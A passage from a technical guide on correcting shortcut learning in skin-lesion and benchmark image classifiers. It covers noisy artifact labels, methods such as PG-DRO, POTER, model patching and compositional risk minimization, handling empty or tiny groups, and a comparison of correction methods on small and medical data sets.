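Errors in the expert labels do less harm because the method averages the labeled images into prototypes. If one in ten images behind each prototype is mislabeled, the two prototypes move toward each other, but the boundary halfway between them stays roughly where it was. Errors added later to the estimated labels affect training directly, on top of the errors those estimates already contain.

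Plain reweighting of a linear classifier reached 58.6% in the same study, which is better than SpurCon with 20% of its estimated labels flipped. However, reweighting used labels without the added errors and would probably lose accuracy with them too. The results also vary by about four points between random seeds, and the smallest test group has only 27 images, so a single lesion changes that group's accuracy by 3.7 points. The test is therefore better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its exact size.

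### Labels for only a few images

Often, most of the training images have no artifact labels. *Spread Spurious Attribute* runs Group DRO on the groups that its pseudo-labeling detector, described earlier, predicts for these images.

*Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group* describes PG-DRO, a variant that keeps the detector's uncertainty. The background of a Waterbirds picture may show both a shore and a lake, and a ruler may barely enter the frame of a skin photograph. A yes-or-no label would put each of these images entirely in one group. In PG-DRO, a photograph of a malignant lesion with a 70% probability of showing a ruler counts 0.7 toward the group "malignant with ruler" and 0.3 toward "malignant without ruler". It counts nothing toward the benign groups because the diagnosis is known.

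If $Q_{ig}$ is the degree to which image $i$ belongs to group $g$, the group's effective size is $\tilde n_g = \sum_i Q_{ig}$, and training minimizes

$$\max_g \left\{ \frac{1}{\tilde n_g} \sum_{i} Q_{ig}\, \ell(\theta; (x_i, y_i)) + \frac{C}{\sqrt{\tilde n_g}} \right\}$$

When every $Q_{ig}$ is 0 or 1, this is Group DRO with the size adjustment.

Small probabilities can add up, however. If the detector gives a 2% probability of "no ruler" to each of the 900 malignant images that contain a ruler, they add the equivalent of 18 images to a group of 100. This could dilute the group as much as labeling errors would, so the clinic should check that the detector's probabilities for wrong labels are close to zero.

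The table shows worst-group accuracy when the detector trains on all, a tenth or a twentieth of the labeled validation set. The figures for Spread Spurious Attribute come from its own paper.

| Worst-group accuracy (%) | All | 10% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Waterbirds** | | | |
| Spread Spurious Attribute | 89.0 | 88.9 | 87.1 |
| PG-DRO | 91.0 | 90.3 | 89.2 |
| **CelebA** | | | |
| Spread Spurious Attribute | 89.8 | 90.0 | 86.7 |
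| PG-DRO | 90.0 | 90.6 | 89.4 |

In the same comparison, Group DRO with true labels for every training image reached 90.7% on Waterbirds and 88.7% on CelebA, so a few dozen to a thousand labels gave nearly the same result. The dilution figures above would suggest a larger loss. The loss may be smaller because Group DRO, unlike fixed weights, can raise a diluted group's weight. These detectors may also have benefited from fairly balanced training images, at least on Waterbirds, where 5% of the validation set still contains about seven waterbirds on land among 60 images.

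With the same detector, PG-DRO, which uses the detector's probabilities, scored 1.7 to 3.0 points higher on Waterbirds and 0 to 1.9 points higher on CelebA than Group DRO with yes-or-no labels. The advantage was larger on simulated data, where the detector trained on only 100 labeled points and PG-DRO scored 90.8% against 82.8% for Group DRO. The improvement on the real data sets is modest, but it takes almost no extra work because the detector already produces the probabilities.

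### Labels for the validation set only

If the clinic has labeled only its validation images, it can train a detector on them and use it to label the training set, or it can refit the final layer on them. In published results, last-layer retraining is about two points ahead of PG-DRO on Waterbirds and about two points behind on CelebA. Last-layer retraining is simpler and avoids detector errors. A detector makes more sense when the features are poor, because the clinic can use its labels to retrain the whole network.

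The clinic also uses the artifact labels on its validation images to choose the training settings. If those labels are wrong, it may select a network that relies on rulers, and it will not be able to detect the mistake from validation accuracy. The clinic should therefore label the validation images as carefully as the test images.

### A second artifact that nobody labeled

Balancing the ruler groups does not address other artifacts. Suppose that dark corners appear on half of the malignant images and a tenth of the benign ones, independently of rulers. The odds ratio between dark corners and malignancy stays at 9 after balancing, so dark corners become the best remaining shortcut once the ruler is no longer useful.

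Balancing can also strengthen a weak shortcut. Suppose 40 of the 100 malignant lesions without a ruler come from one camera that produces dark corners, and 6% of all other images have them. In the original data, the odds ratio between dark corners and malignancy is 1.6, which a network might ignore. After balancing, the 100 images count as much as the 8,100 benign ones without a ruler, and the odds ratio rises to 4.7. Smaller groups are more likely to come from a single camera, clinic or doctor.

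If the clinic suspects another artifact, it can label that artifact and cross it with the ruler to form groups. The CelebA experiment with 64 groups suggests that a few unnecessary attributes do limited harm. But CelebA is about 16 times as large as the clinic's data set, whose smallest group can be split by at most one more attribute.

### Wrong diagnoses

A wrong ruler label only puts an image in the wrong group, while a wrong diagnosis also trains the network on a wrong answer. Wrong diagnoses contaminate the smallest group much faster than wrong ruler labels do. If 1% of the clinic's diagnoses are wrong in each direction, 81 benign lesions without a ruler join the group "malignant without ruler", which then has 180 images, 45% of them benign. Reweighting would multiply the loss on each of those 81 images by 13.9, instead of the 0.3 it would use if they were labeled correctly.

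Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, measured the damage from label noise by flipping a share of the class labels in the training data. They compared their own method, POTER, with others including automatic feature reweighting, which up-weights images with high loss, and KNN-RAD, a later version of RAD that first corrects each label to agree with those of similar images.

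| Worst-group accuracy (%) | 0% wrong | 10% wrong | 20% wrong | 30% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Waterbirds** | | | | |
| Group DRO | 90.6 | 72.9 | 54.3 | 52.2 |
| Automatic feature reweighting | 88.3 | 58.7 | 61.2 | 52.9 |
| KNN-RAD | 91.0 | 82.4 | 74.7 | 68.9 |
| POTER | 90.9 | 89.4 | 87.9 | 85.3 |
| **CelebA** | | | | |
| Group DRO | 89.3 | 66.9 | 59.5 | 54.8 |
| Automatic feature reweighting | 80.9 | 69.4 | 67.7 | 58.8 |
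| KNN-RAD | 83.9 | 80.0 | 78.1 | 70.2 |
| POTER | 90.4 | 87.6 | 82.8 | 78.2 |

On CelebA, Group DRO's performance fell by 22 points when 10% of the class labels were wrong. Last-layer retraining lost three or four points when 10% of the artifact labels were wrong, although the two experiments trained different parts of the network. On Waterbirds, a 10% error rate in class labels would put about 350 mislabeled landbirds in the same group as the 50 or so correctly labeled waterbirds on land. Group DRO would then put most of its weight on a group in which seven of every eight images have the wrong class label.

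POTER avoids using the loss to decide which images matter. It weights each training image by its similarity to a small set of trusted images:

1. Build a reference set from validation images with correct class and group labels, giving most or all of the weight to the minority groups.
2. Compute features for all images with a network pretrained on ordinary photographs. This network has never seen the task's labels.
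3. Within each class, find the cheapest way to move the training images' total weight onto the reference images, where the cost of a move is the squared distance between features. This is an optimal transport problem.
4. For each training image $i$, read off its dual potential $f_i$, which measures how much the total cost would change if that image had slightly more weight. A low value means that the image resembles the reference set.
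5. Give the image a weight proportional to $e^{-f_i/\tau}$, and train the network once with these weights.

The constant $\tau$ controls how uneven the weights are. Suppose $\tau = 0.3$ and the potentials are 0.2 for a malignant lesion without a ruler, 1.0 for a malignant lesion with a ruler and 1.3 for a benign lesion with the wrong diagnosis. The malignant lesion without a ruler then gets 14 times the weight of the one with a ruler and 39 times the weight of the misdiagnosed benign lesion.

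Matching only within classes matters because a benign lesion without a ruler could otherwise get a high weight for resembling the malignant reference images, which also have no rulers.

POTER was also fairly stable when the errors affected only the minority groups. With 60% of those labels wrong, its worst-group accuracy was 78.3% on Waterbirds and 84.8% on CelebA, while KNN-RAD's was 7.5% and 63.7%. Correcting labels by comparing them with those of similar images fails if most of the similar images are mislabeled too.

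These results are less certain for the clinic for two reasons. First, POTER had correctly labeled validation images, and the noise comparison omits the obvious alternative, last-layer retraining on the same images. Second, the method depends on features that distinguish a mislabeled image from a real member of its class. Features from a network pretrained on ordinary photographs can separate ducks from sparrows but may barely separate early melanomas from moles. In that case, a benign lesion without a ruler that was mislabeled as cancer would resemble the reference cancers and get a high weight. Features from a network trained on skin images might work better, but Jo and colleagues did not report a test on medical data.

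### Auditing the labels and choosing a method

The clinic can find out how bad its labels are before it trains anything, by checking a random sample from each labeled group.

1. Draw 50 images from each of the four labeled groups, and have someone mark the rulers without seeing the existing labels. This takes about 35 minutes.
2. Estimate the error rates. If 16 of the 50 images labeled "malignant without ruler" contain a ruler, about 45 of the 140 in that group do. Another 860 malignant images have a ruler label, so the detector misses about 45 rulers in 905, or 5%. The same calculation for the benign images gives the rate of false alarms.
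3. Estimate what balancing would achieve. Average the share of images with a ruler over the two malignant groups, and do the same for the two benign groups. With shares of 32% and 100% for the malignant groups and 68% and 0% for the benign ones, the averages are 66% and 34%, and the odds ratio after balancing would be about 3.8.
4. Have a dermatologist review the diagnoses in the sample labeled "malignant without ruler". If more than a few are wrong, review the whole group before using any method that increases its weight.
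5. Note any other artifact in the sample, and compare how often it appears in each group.

If fewer than a tenth of the images in each labeled minority group are mislabeled, the clinic can use the method it would have chosen with perfect labels.

If the share is between a tenth and a half, the clinic should check every image labeled as minority. With a 10% error rate, checking the 180 images labeled "malignant without ruler" takes half an hour and lowers the odds ratio after balancing from 8.4 to 2.8. Checking the 1,620 labeled "benign with ruler" takes another four and a half hours and lowers it to about 1. The clinic can skip the other 8,200 images, because the few errors among them hardly affect the balance. If the clinic cannot spare the time, PG-DRO is a reasonable substitute.

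When more than half of the images in a minority group have the wrong artifact label and nobody can correct them, the clinic should leave those labels out of training. It can label a held-out set by hand and refit the model's final layer on that set. Alternatively, it can use a method that infers which images belong to the minority group, provided it has enough hand-labeled images to choose the method's settings.

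Using a different detector cut-off for each class also improves the group labels and takes less work. This is possible because the clinic knows the diagnosis of every training image. Missed rulers contaminate the group of cancers without a ruler, so malignant images need a cut-off that misses few rulers. False alarms contaminate the group of benign lesions with a ruler, so benign images need a cut-off that gives few false alarms. Suppose the cut-off for malignant images misses 1% of rulers and gives false alarms on 15% of images without one, while the cut-off for benign images misses 15% and gives false alarms on 1%. Both labeled minority groups are then about 90% correct, and the odds ratio between ruler and malignancy after balancing is 1.4, compared with 3.7 for a single cut-off with 5% errors of both kinds.

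## Artifact groups that are empty or nearly empty

Better labels can correct group assignments, but they cannot supply images for a group that has none. The best-documented case in dermoscopy is a colored patch in the ISIC Archive. *Interpretations are Useful* (Rieger, Singh and colleagues, 2019) uses 21,654 skin images from the archive with a definite diagnosis, 19,372 benign and 2,282 malignant. About half of the benign images show a colored patch beside the lesion, and none of the malignant ones do.

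Other downloads of the same images gave slightly different totals. Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, found patches in 8,973 of 19,298 benign images (46%) and in none of 2,506 malignant ones. *Regularizing Explanations in Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) reports patches in 9,209 of 19,370 benign images (48%). According to *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* (2025), researchers studying moles in children placed the patches next to healthy lesions. The patched images therefore come from a single study and probably share other features, such as young skin and perhaps one camera.

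Nauta and colleagues measured how much an ordinary classifier relied on the patch. When they pasted patches from benign images beside 361 cancers from the test set, sensitivity fell from 88.6% to 19.1%. Replacing the patches in benign test images with artificial skin lowered specificity from 99.9% to 78.8%. Standard evaluation had not revealed this reliance, because the classifier found 90% of the cancers in the unmodified test set.

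### Why weighting cannot help

Suppose the clinic's data lacked the 100 malignant lesions without a ruler, leaving 9,900 images in three groups. Network A judges the lesion in every image and has a mean loss of 0.35 in each group. Network B does the same when there is a ruler, but when there is none, it gives a 0.1% probability of malignancy without considering the lesion.

| Mean loss | Network A | Network B |
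|---|---|---|
| Benign, no ruler (8,100 images) | 0.35 | 0.001 |
| Benign, ruler (900) | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Malignant, ruler (900) | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| ERM objective | 0.35 | 0.064 |
| Equal group weights | 0.35 | 0.234 |
| Group DRO objective | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Malignant, no ruler (no images) | 0.35 | 6.9 |

B has the lower loss under ERM and under equal weights, and the two networks tie under Group DRO. No other weighting of the three observed groups can favor A, because B's loss is lower than A's in one group and equal in the other two. The rule "no ruler means benign" is right on every training image without a ruler, so it never adds to the loss under any of these methods.

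The formulas also fail when a group is empty. Inverse-frequency weights and the group-size adjustment both divide by the group's size, which is zero, and subsampling every group to the size of the smallest would leave no images. The clinic has to remove the empty group from its list before training, so the training objective doesn't include that group.

In practice, Group DRO might still produce a network like A, since the images with a ruler force it to learn something about lesions. But the clinic cannot tell from the training images which network it has. Determining that requires new images or an assumption about how the artifact and the lesion combine.

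### Dropping, cropping or painting over the artifact

The simplest assumption is that the classifier doesn't need the images that contain the shortcut. Rieger and colleagues trained one network on all their images and another on only the images without patches. On test images without patches, the first had an AUC of 0.87 and the second 0.88. A third network, trained with a penalty on the importance it gave to the patch region, had an AUC of 0.89. The three results are close, so dropping thousands of benign images did not measurably reduce performance.

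The clinic would lose more by dropping its single-class images, which are the ones without a ruler and make up 8,100 of the 9,900 images in its three-group data. The 1,800 images with a ruler are half benign and half malignant, so a network trained on them alone can't use the ruler to predict the class. The clinic could then require a ruler in every new photograph, which would cost little and keep the classifier within the conditions it was trained for.

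Without such a requirement, a network may respond badly to an artifact it has never seen. Nauta and colleagues painted over every patch in the training images with artificial skin (inpainting) and retrained the classifier. When they pasted patches beside the 361 cancers, its sensitivity fell from 83.9% to 51.2%, even though it had never had a chance to learn that a patch means benign. The original classifier did much worse, at 19.1%. To check whether the patches had covered something important, the researchers inpainted the same regions instead and found no similar drop. They suggest that the predictions were unreliable because the patches were unlike anything in the training data.

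The clinic could also inpaint the artifact in every new image before classifying it, but inpainting can lower the classifier's sensitivity. When Nauta and colleagues inpainted random regions of test images without patches, the retrained classifier's sensitivity fell from 86.8% to 79.3%. In many of the images with the largest changes, the inpainted region covered part of the lesion. In a few, inpainting over ruler markings lowered the predicted probability of cancer, which suggests that the classifier also relied on rulers.

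Cropping to the lesion needs no extra model, but the clinic must crop new images in the same way. Cropping fails when the artifact touches the lesion, and can cut off the lesion's border, which dermatologists use for diagnosis.

### Collecting or borrowing the missing images

Taking new photographs is the only remedy that needs no assumption. The clinic could photograph each suspicious lesion with and without a ruler. In its data, half of the lesions with a ruler are malignant, so photographing about 100 such lesions both ways would give about 50 images of cancers without a ruler. Each pair would also show how much the ruler changes the model's prediction.

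Borrowing images from another hospital is faster but can create a new shortcut. If the clinic adds 100 cancers without a ruler from hospital B and nothing else from there, the rule "hospital B means malignant" correctly classifies all 100. The network can learn to recognize hospital B's camera or lighting and still classify the clinic's own cancers without a ruler as benign. The colored patches probably became a shortcut similarly, when the archive took in a collection that contained only benign lesions. The clinic should also borrow benign lesions without a ruler from hospital B, ideally as many as the cancers.

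### Pasting the artifact onto the other class

The third approach is to create the missing images, which for the colored patches means pasting them onto cancer images. If 46% of benign images have a patch, pasting one onto about 1,165 of the 2,506 cancer images gives both classes the same rate, so the patch no longer predicts the class.

This method assumes that a pasted patch affects the network in the same way as a real one, but pasted patches may have visible edges or the wrong lighting. If only cancers had pasted patches, a network could learn that a real patch means benign and a pasted one means malignant. To prevent this, the clinic should also paste patches onto benign images that have none. Pasted patches can also overlap the lesion, so their position needs checking. Nauta and colleagues had to discard 131 of 492 cancers for this reason.

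The clinic is missing images of cancers without a ruler, so it would have to remove rulers instead of adding them. This means inpainting the rulers out of some of its 900 cancer images, and inpainting similar regions in benign images so that the inpainting doesn't help predict the diagnosis.

### Model patching

Instead of cutting and pasting, a generative network can learn to add or remove the artifact. Goel, Gu and colleagues (2020), in *Model Patching*, do this in two stages:

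1. Within each class, train a CycleGAN, a pair of networks that translate images from one group to the other and back. For the skin images, it learns to add a colored patch to a benign lesion and to remove one. (The researchers call the patches bandages.)
2. Train the classifier on real and translated images, with a consistency penalty if its predictions differ between the versions of an image. The rest of the objective takes the worst group loss within each class and averages these over the classes.

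If a network gives a benign lesion a 20% probability of malignancy without a patch and 0% with one, the consistency penalty averages 0.075 over the two versions. Goel and colleagues multiplied this penalty by 10 or 50 on the skin images. With the smaller multiplier, the penalty is 0.75, more than three times the ordinary loss of 0.22 on the version without a patch. A network that relies on patches is therefore penalized whenever its prediction from the lesion alone is uncertain.

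However, the method translates images only within a class. The training set had 8,062 benign lesions without a patch, 7,420 benign lesions with one and 1,843 malignant lesions without one. Because no malignant lesion had a patch, a CycleGAN could not be trained for that class, and the group of malignant lesions with patches stayed empty. The method relies on the hope that a network that ignores patches on benign lesions will also ignore them on malignant ones.

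The results support that hope only indirectly. Accuracy on cancers was 65.6% for ERM, 65.0% for Group DRO and 78.9% for model patching, but none of these cancers had a patch. (An appendix labels matching figures as validation results.) Goel and colleagues also pasted patches onto cancers, but for those images they reported heatmaps of the regions that influenced the network's predictions rather than accuracy.

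Some of the 13-point gain may come from a change in the cut-off. ERM and model patching both had an AUC of 92.5%, so model patching was no better overall at ranking cancers above benign lesions. Its objective gives both classes equal weight, which tends to raise sensitivity. However, the equal AUC does not prove that the cut-off explains the gain, because ERM can raise its AUC by using patches to identify benign lesions.

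### Assuming that class and artifact add up

Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *Compositional Risk Minimization*, make an assumption that is strong enough to work out the missing group mathematically. They assume that the probability of an image $x$, given its class $y$ and artifact label $a$, has the form

$$p(x \mid y, a) = \frac{1}{Z(y,a)} \exp\big(-E_1(x, y) - E_2(x, a)\big)$$

The function $E_1$ depends on the class and $E_2$ on the artifact, and $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. In logarithms the two contributions add, so three groups determine the fourth up to a constant:

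$$\log p(x \mid \text{mal., none}) = \log p(x \mid \text{ben., none}) + \log p(x \mid \text{mal., ruler}) - \log p(x \mid \text{ben., ruler}) + \text{const}$$

Suppose each image has two features, one for disease and one for the ruler. Benign lesions without a ruler are centered on (0, 0), benign lesions with a ruler on (0, 4) and malignant lesions with a ruler on (3, 4), all with a standard deviation of 1 in each direction. The formula gives the center of the missing group, malignant lesions without a ruler, as (0, 0) + (3, 4) − (0, 4) = (3, 0).

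A typical cancer without a ruler is therefore at (3, 0). The best possible classifier for the three observed groups, weighted equally, gives it a 2.9% probability of malignancy, because (0, 0) is the nearest center. Adding the inferred fourth group raises the probability to 98.9%.

Compositional risk minimization (CRM) applies this to deep networks:

1. Train a network to predict the class and the artifact together, with a score for each group that is the sum of a class term, an artifact term and an offset.
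2. Calculate the offset for every group, including the missing one, by averaging over all the training images.
3. For a new image, treat all four groups as equally likely, and add the probabilities of the two malignant groups.

To test this, Mahajan and colleagues deleted one group at a time from the training and validation sets of standard benchmarks and kept every group in the test set. The table gives worst-group accuracy, averaged over the choice of deleted group.

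| Worst-group accuracy (%) | ERM | Group DRO | CRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, all groups present | 62.3 | 87.3 | 86.0 |
| Waterbirds, one group missing | 43.0 | 42.3 | 78.7 |
| CelebA, all groups present | 52.0 | 91.0 | 89.0 |
| CelebA, one group missing | 39.0 | 67.8 | 81.8 |
| MetaShift, all groups present | 63.0 | 80.7 | 74.7 |
| MetaShift, one group missing | 60.5 | 63.8 | 73.4 |

Group DRO lost 45 points on Waterbirds and ended up no better than ERM, as expected from the argument about weighting, while CRM lost about seven points. The calculated offsets are essential to CRM, since replacing them with the offsets learned in the first step reduced its Waterbirds result from 78.7% to 55.7%. With all groups present, Group DRO outperformed CRM on all three data sets, so CRM makes most sense when a group is missing.

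The method also could not separate the disease term from the ruler term if every cancer had a ruler and no benign lesion did. The clinic would then have only two groups, and any part of the disease term could move into the ruler term without changing the fit. Mahajan and colleagues prove that, in general, the method cannot be relied on for groups outside what they call the discrete affine hull of the observed groups. With two classes and one artifact, observing three of the four groups is enough for the hull to include the fourth.

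With seven artifacts and two classes, there are 256 groups. If the class and all seven artifacts contributed additively, nine well-chosen groups would determine the rest, for instance benign lesions with no artifacts, malignant lesions with no artifacts, and benign lesions with each artifact alone. Additivity is much harder to believe for seven artifacts than for a ruler alone.

The assumption could fail even with one ruler. If doctors put rulers beside only large cancers, but beside benign lesions of any size, the cancers with a ruler differ in size from the missing group, cancers without one. The formula would then describe large cancers without a ruler, and the classifier could still miss small ones. Mahajan and colleagues did not test CRM on medical images, but the clinic can get some evidence by choosing a second artifact for which it has all four groups, leaving one out of training,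 and checking whether CRM recovers accuracy on that group.

### Reporting the group as untested

If none of this is feasible, the clinic should say that it does not know how the classifier performs on the missing group. Published results on the colored-patch images can obscure the fact that a group is missing. *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (2023) notes that researchers usually divide the images into three groups: benign without a patch, benign with a patch, and malignant. The lowest of the three accuracies is then treated as worst-group accuracy, although none of them measures performance on malignant images with a patch, where the classifier is most likely to fail.

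The clinic should keep a row for the missing group in its results table, marked "0 images, accuracy unknown". It should also decide what happens when such an image arrives. For colored patches, a detector could send every image with a patch to a dermatologist. The same rule would not work for lesions without a ruler, because they make up 82% of the clinic's images.

### What happens with 5 to 100 images

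The method can still train on a nearly empty group, but each image in that group has a very large influence. In the table, the clinic's other three groups keep their usual sizes, and only the number of malignant lesions without a ruler changes.

| Images in the group | Weight per image | Total images after subsampling | Effect of one test error (points) | Lowest plausible accuracy after a perfect score |
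|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 495 | 20 | 20 | 55% |
| 10 | 248 | 40 | 10 | 74% |
| 20 | 124 | 80 | 5 | 86% |
| 50 | 50 | 200 | 2 | 94% |
| 100 | 25 | 400 | 1 | 97% |

(The last two columns assume that the clinic tests on every image in the group, and the last gives the lower end of a one-sided 95% interval.)

With group-balanced sampling, each image appears about as many times per epoch as its weight in the table, so a network would train on each image in a group of 10 about 250 times in the first epoch. One wrong diagnosis among the 10 carries as much weight as 810 images of benign lesions without a ruler.

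Overfitting appears even in larger groups. When Goel and colleagues trained with Group DRO on Waterbirds, the loss on landbirds on water, a group with 184 training images, was much higher in validation than in training. Their consistency penalty narrowed the gap. Model patching suits this situation better than an empty group, because it has images from both groups in each class to translate between. It reached a worst-group accuracy of 89.1%, compared with 83.8% for Group DRO, although it had only 56 images of waterbirds on land to learn the translation from. ERM training on the translated images gave only 76.9%, so the consistency penalty and the class-wise objective matter too.

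Test accuracy on small groups is also noisy. With five test images, a classifier that is right 80% of the time gets a perfect score in 33% of cases and 60% or less in 26%.

### Merging groups and capping weights

Merging the nearly empty group with its neighbor stabilizes the loss estimate but can hide a high loss on the small group. If the clinic merges its 10 cancers without a ruler with the 900 that have one, the 10 make up 1.1% of the new group. Even if their mean loss is 4.41, as it is for the ruler-only network, they add less than 0.05 to the merged group's mean loss. Merging is reasonable only when the groups remain separated by the main artifact, as when cancers without a ruler that have dark corners are merged with those that have neither.

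Some researchers discard small groups. In NICO++, a benchmark of 60 classes in six contexts, the usual procedure removes from training every group with fewer than 75 images, which leaves 337 of 360 groups. Applying this procedure to the clinic's data would leave a nearly empty group with no training images.

Capping the weights is a better compromise. When 10 cancers have no ruler, the odds ratio between ruler and malignancy is 810. Full weighting reduces it to 1, but the weighted loss is then only as precise as a plain mean over 156 images. If the clinic caps each image's weight at 50, the odds ratio is 5 and the loss is as precise as a plain mean over about 1,600 images. The ruler is still informative, but far less so than without weighting.

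Group DRO can also cap the weight on each group. If the cap is half of the total weight, the worst case puts half on each of the two groups with the highest losses. With the group losses from the earlier example (0.05, 0.6, 1.2 and 0.15), the objective is 0.9 instead of 1.2. Training then still puts weight on benign lesions with a ruler when the smallest group has a higher loss. The hierarchical ambiguity sets of Jo and colleagues similarly limit how far the group proportions may move from those in the training data, but their experiments do not use this limit.

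### When the group-size adjustment is too strong

With $C = 2$, a group of 10 images has an adjustment $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ of 0.632. The loss cannot be negative, so the group's adjusted loss is at least 0.632, even when the network has memorized all 10 images.

The other groups can then get much worse without affecting the objective. The adjustment for benign lesions without a ruler is only 0.022, so their loss could rise to 0.61 before they became the worst group. A network that gives every image a 50% probability has a loss of 0.69, so a loss of 0.61 would be close to guessing. Meanwhile, most of the weight would be on 10 images with no loss left to reduce. The clinic should use a smaller constant for a group this small. With $C = 0.5$, the limit falls from 0.61 to 0.15.

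### Allowing for a badly sampled group

The few images in a small group may also be unrepresentative. Hierarchical ambiguity sets, described earlier, allow for this by shifting each image's features, up to a maximum distance that is larger for smaller groups. When that distance is small, this is roughly the same as adding a penalty to the loss, equal to the distance times the size of the loss's gradient with respect to the features. Training then favors a network whose predictions do not change sharply near the group's few images.

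As well as the CelebA test with glasses, Jo and colleagues ran a test on Waterbirds with an unrepresentative training sample of the minority group. For waterbirds on land, they trained on waterfowl, such as mallards and grebes, and tested on seabirds, such as gulls and pelicans. Their method reached a worst-group accuracy of 93.7%, compared with 91.7% for Group DRO. Without such shifts, its gains over Group DRO were 0.2 points on Waterbirds and 1.1 on CelebA, so the method mainly protects against an unrepresentative sample.

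The method is hard to tune with very few images. To choose the maximum distance, Jo and colleagues order the images in each group by their features, hold out the 20% at each end in turn, and pick the value that gives the best accuracy on the held-out minority images. In a group of 10 images, each held-out set has two. They did not test the method on a group this small. The method moves the features of real images, so it cannot be applied to an empty group.

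### How to use the few images

When a group has very few images, the clinic must decide whether they are more useful for training or testing. The following rules of thumb come from the arithmetic above, not from experiments.

- **Fewer than 20 images:** Keep them all for testing, and train as if the group were empty. Even 10 images can reveal a collapse. A classifier that is right 80% of the time gets four or fewer of them right in under 1% of cases, while one that is right 20% of the time does so in 97%.
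- **20 to 50 images:** Use cross-validation, cap the weights, keep $C$ small, and prefer last-layer retraining with a strong penalty to retraining the whole network.
- **50 to 100 images:** Use the ordinary methods, after a dermatologist has checked every diagnosis in the group.

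## Comparing the methods on small and medical data sets

Most of the results so far come from Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI, whose smallest groups have between 56 and 1,521 training examples. A hospital may have only ten images in its smallest group, and medical images look very different from photographs of birds and celebrities. Both the size of the smallest group and the type of image change which method does best.

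### A test with eight training images per minority group

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared five ways of correcting a biased classifier on these data sets:

| Data set | Task | Misleading feature |
|---|---|---|
| Squares | Tell dark squares from bright ones | Brightness of the background |
| Smiling | Tell smiling CelebA faces from others | Opacity of a watermark that the researchers added |
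| Blond | Tell blond people in CelebA from others | Gender |
| Camelyon17 | Find breast cancer metastases in tissue images | Color cast, which differs between two hospitals |
| Follicles | Tell early ovarian follicles from growing ones | Size of the follicle |

For each of the first four, they drew two sets of 1,000 images. In the symmetric version, 98% of one class has the misleading feature and 98% of the other class lacks it, so there are two minority groups of 10 images each. In the asymmetric version, half of one class and 2% of the other have the feature, which leaves one minority group of 10 images. Each minority group has eight images for training and two for validation. The odds ratio between feature and class is 2,401 in the symmetric version and 49 in the asymmetric one. The clinic's odds ratio, 81, is between the two.

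Follicles is a real data set of 1,507 images, used unchanged. Its smallest group has 117 images, 93 of them for training. That makes it the closest match to the clinic's 100 malignant lesions without a ruler.

Two of the five methods are last-layer retraining and Group DRO. Two others start from a concept vector $v$, a direction in feature space that separates images with the artifact from images without it. P-ClArC removes this direction from an image's features $a$. If $v$ has length 1 and $z$ is the mean feature vector of images without the artifact, the new features are

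$$a' = a - v\,\big(v \cdot (a - z)\big)$$

RR-ClArC trains the network further with a penalty, $\lambda\,(\nabla_a f \cdot v)^2$, on how much its output $f$ changes along $v$, and does not edit the features.

The fifth method, counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), creates new minority images. In the ruler data it would work like this:

1. Train a generative network on the clinic's images.
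2. Use it to alter each image slightly, until the biased classifier changes its answer. For a cancer with a ruler, the easiest change may be to erase the ruler.
3. Ask a teacher, such as a dermatologist, whether the altered picture still shows a cancer.
4. If it does, the classifier was responding to the wrong thing. Add the altered picture to the training set, labeled as malignant. Discard the picture if the lesion itself has become benign.
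5. Refit the classifier's final layer on the enlarged set.

The new picture shows a malignant lesion without a ruler, the kind of picture the clinic has fewest of. CFKD needs no artifact labels. Delzer and Bender cite an earlier experiment in which it reduced the bias even when the minority groups were empty.

### The results with correct group labels

The table gives worst-group accuracy on new images. Every test set except Follicles has at least 165 images in each group, so the measurements are fairly precise. The last two rows are unweighted means of the rows above them.

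| Worst-group accuracy (%) | Uncorrected | Group DRO | Last-layer retraining | CFKD | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 1.8 | 50.3 | 4.8 | 88.3 | 37.3 | 53.6 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 12.0 | 58.8 | 50.0 | 78.0 | 63.0 | 81.0 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 7.3 | 4.8 | 34.1 | 51.2 | 27.6 | 32.6 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 1.0 | 42.7 | 1.5 | 84.4 | 14.3 | 65.4 |
| Blond, symmetric | 38.2 | 39.4 | 35.8 | 52.1 | 38.8 | 55.8 |
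| Blond, asymmetric | 40.6 | 43.0 | 41.8 | 67.9 | 55.8 | 66.1 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 9.2 | 53.9 | 23.0 | 45.9 | 62.6 | 68.7 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 42.1 | 75.6 | 60.5 | 36.2 | 65.3 | 54.9 |
| Follicles | 48.1 | 66.7 | 70.8 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| Mean of all nine | 22.3 | 48.4 | 35.8 | 63.4 | 47.9 | 60.5 |
| Mean of the three medical rows | 33.1 | 65.4 | 51.4 | 49.6 | 64.9 | 63.4 |

Delzer and Bender conclude that methods based on explanations generally beat last-layer retraining and Group DRO, and that CFKD was the most consistent. The means over all nine rows support these conclusions. But on the medical images alone, CFKD has the lowest mean of the five methods and Group DRO has the highest.

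Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of measure. Delzer and Bender ranked the methods by group-balanced accuracy, and CFKD came first on six of the nine data sets, including Follicles. By this measure, CFKD's mean on the medical data is 79.3%, close to Group DRO's 77.6%.

CFKD clearly failed only on asymmetric Camelyon17, where group-balanced accuracy stayed at 75.4% and worst-group accuracy fell by six points. The altered tissue images looked plausible, but the researchers could not tell whether the alterations had changed the diagnosis, so they could not find the fault. A clinic without a dermatologist to inspect the altered lesions would have the same problem.

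### How the design affected each method

Three choices probably made Group DRO and last-layer retraining look worse than they would in a clinic that followed the earlier sections.

The first is that Delzer and Bender gave every method the same biased network to correct. Group DRO normally replaces ordinary training, but here it started from a network that had already fitted every training image on seven of the nine data sets. That left it little loss to work with, and it often needed several hundred epochs to reach its best result. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Group DRO did worst on Symmetric Smiling, one of the two data sets that the network had not fitted.

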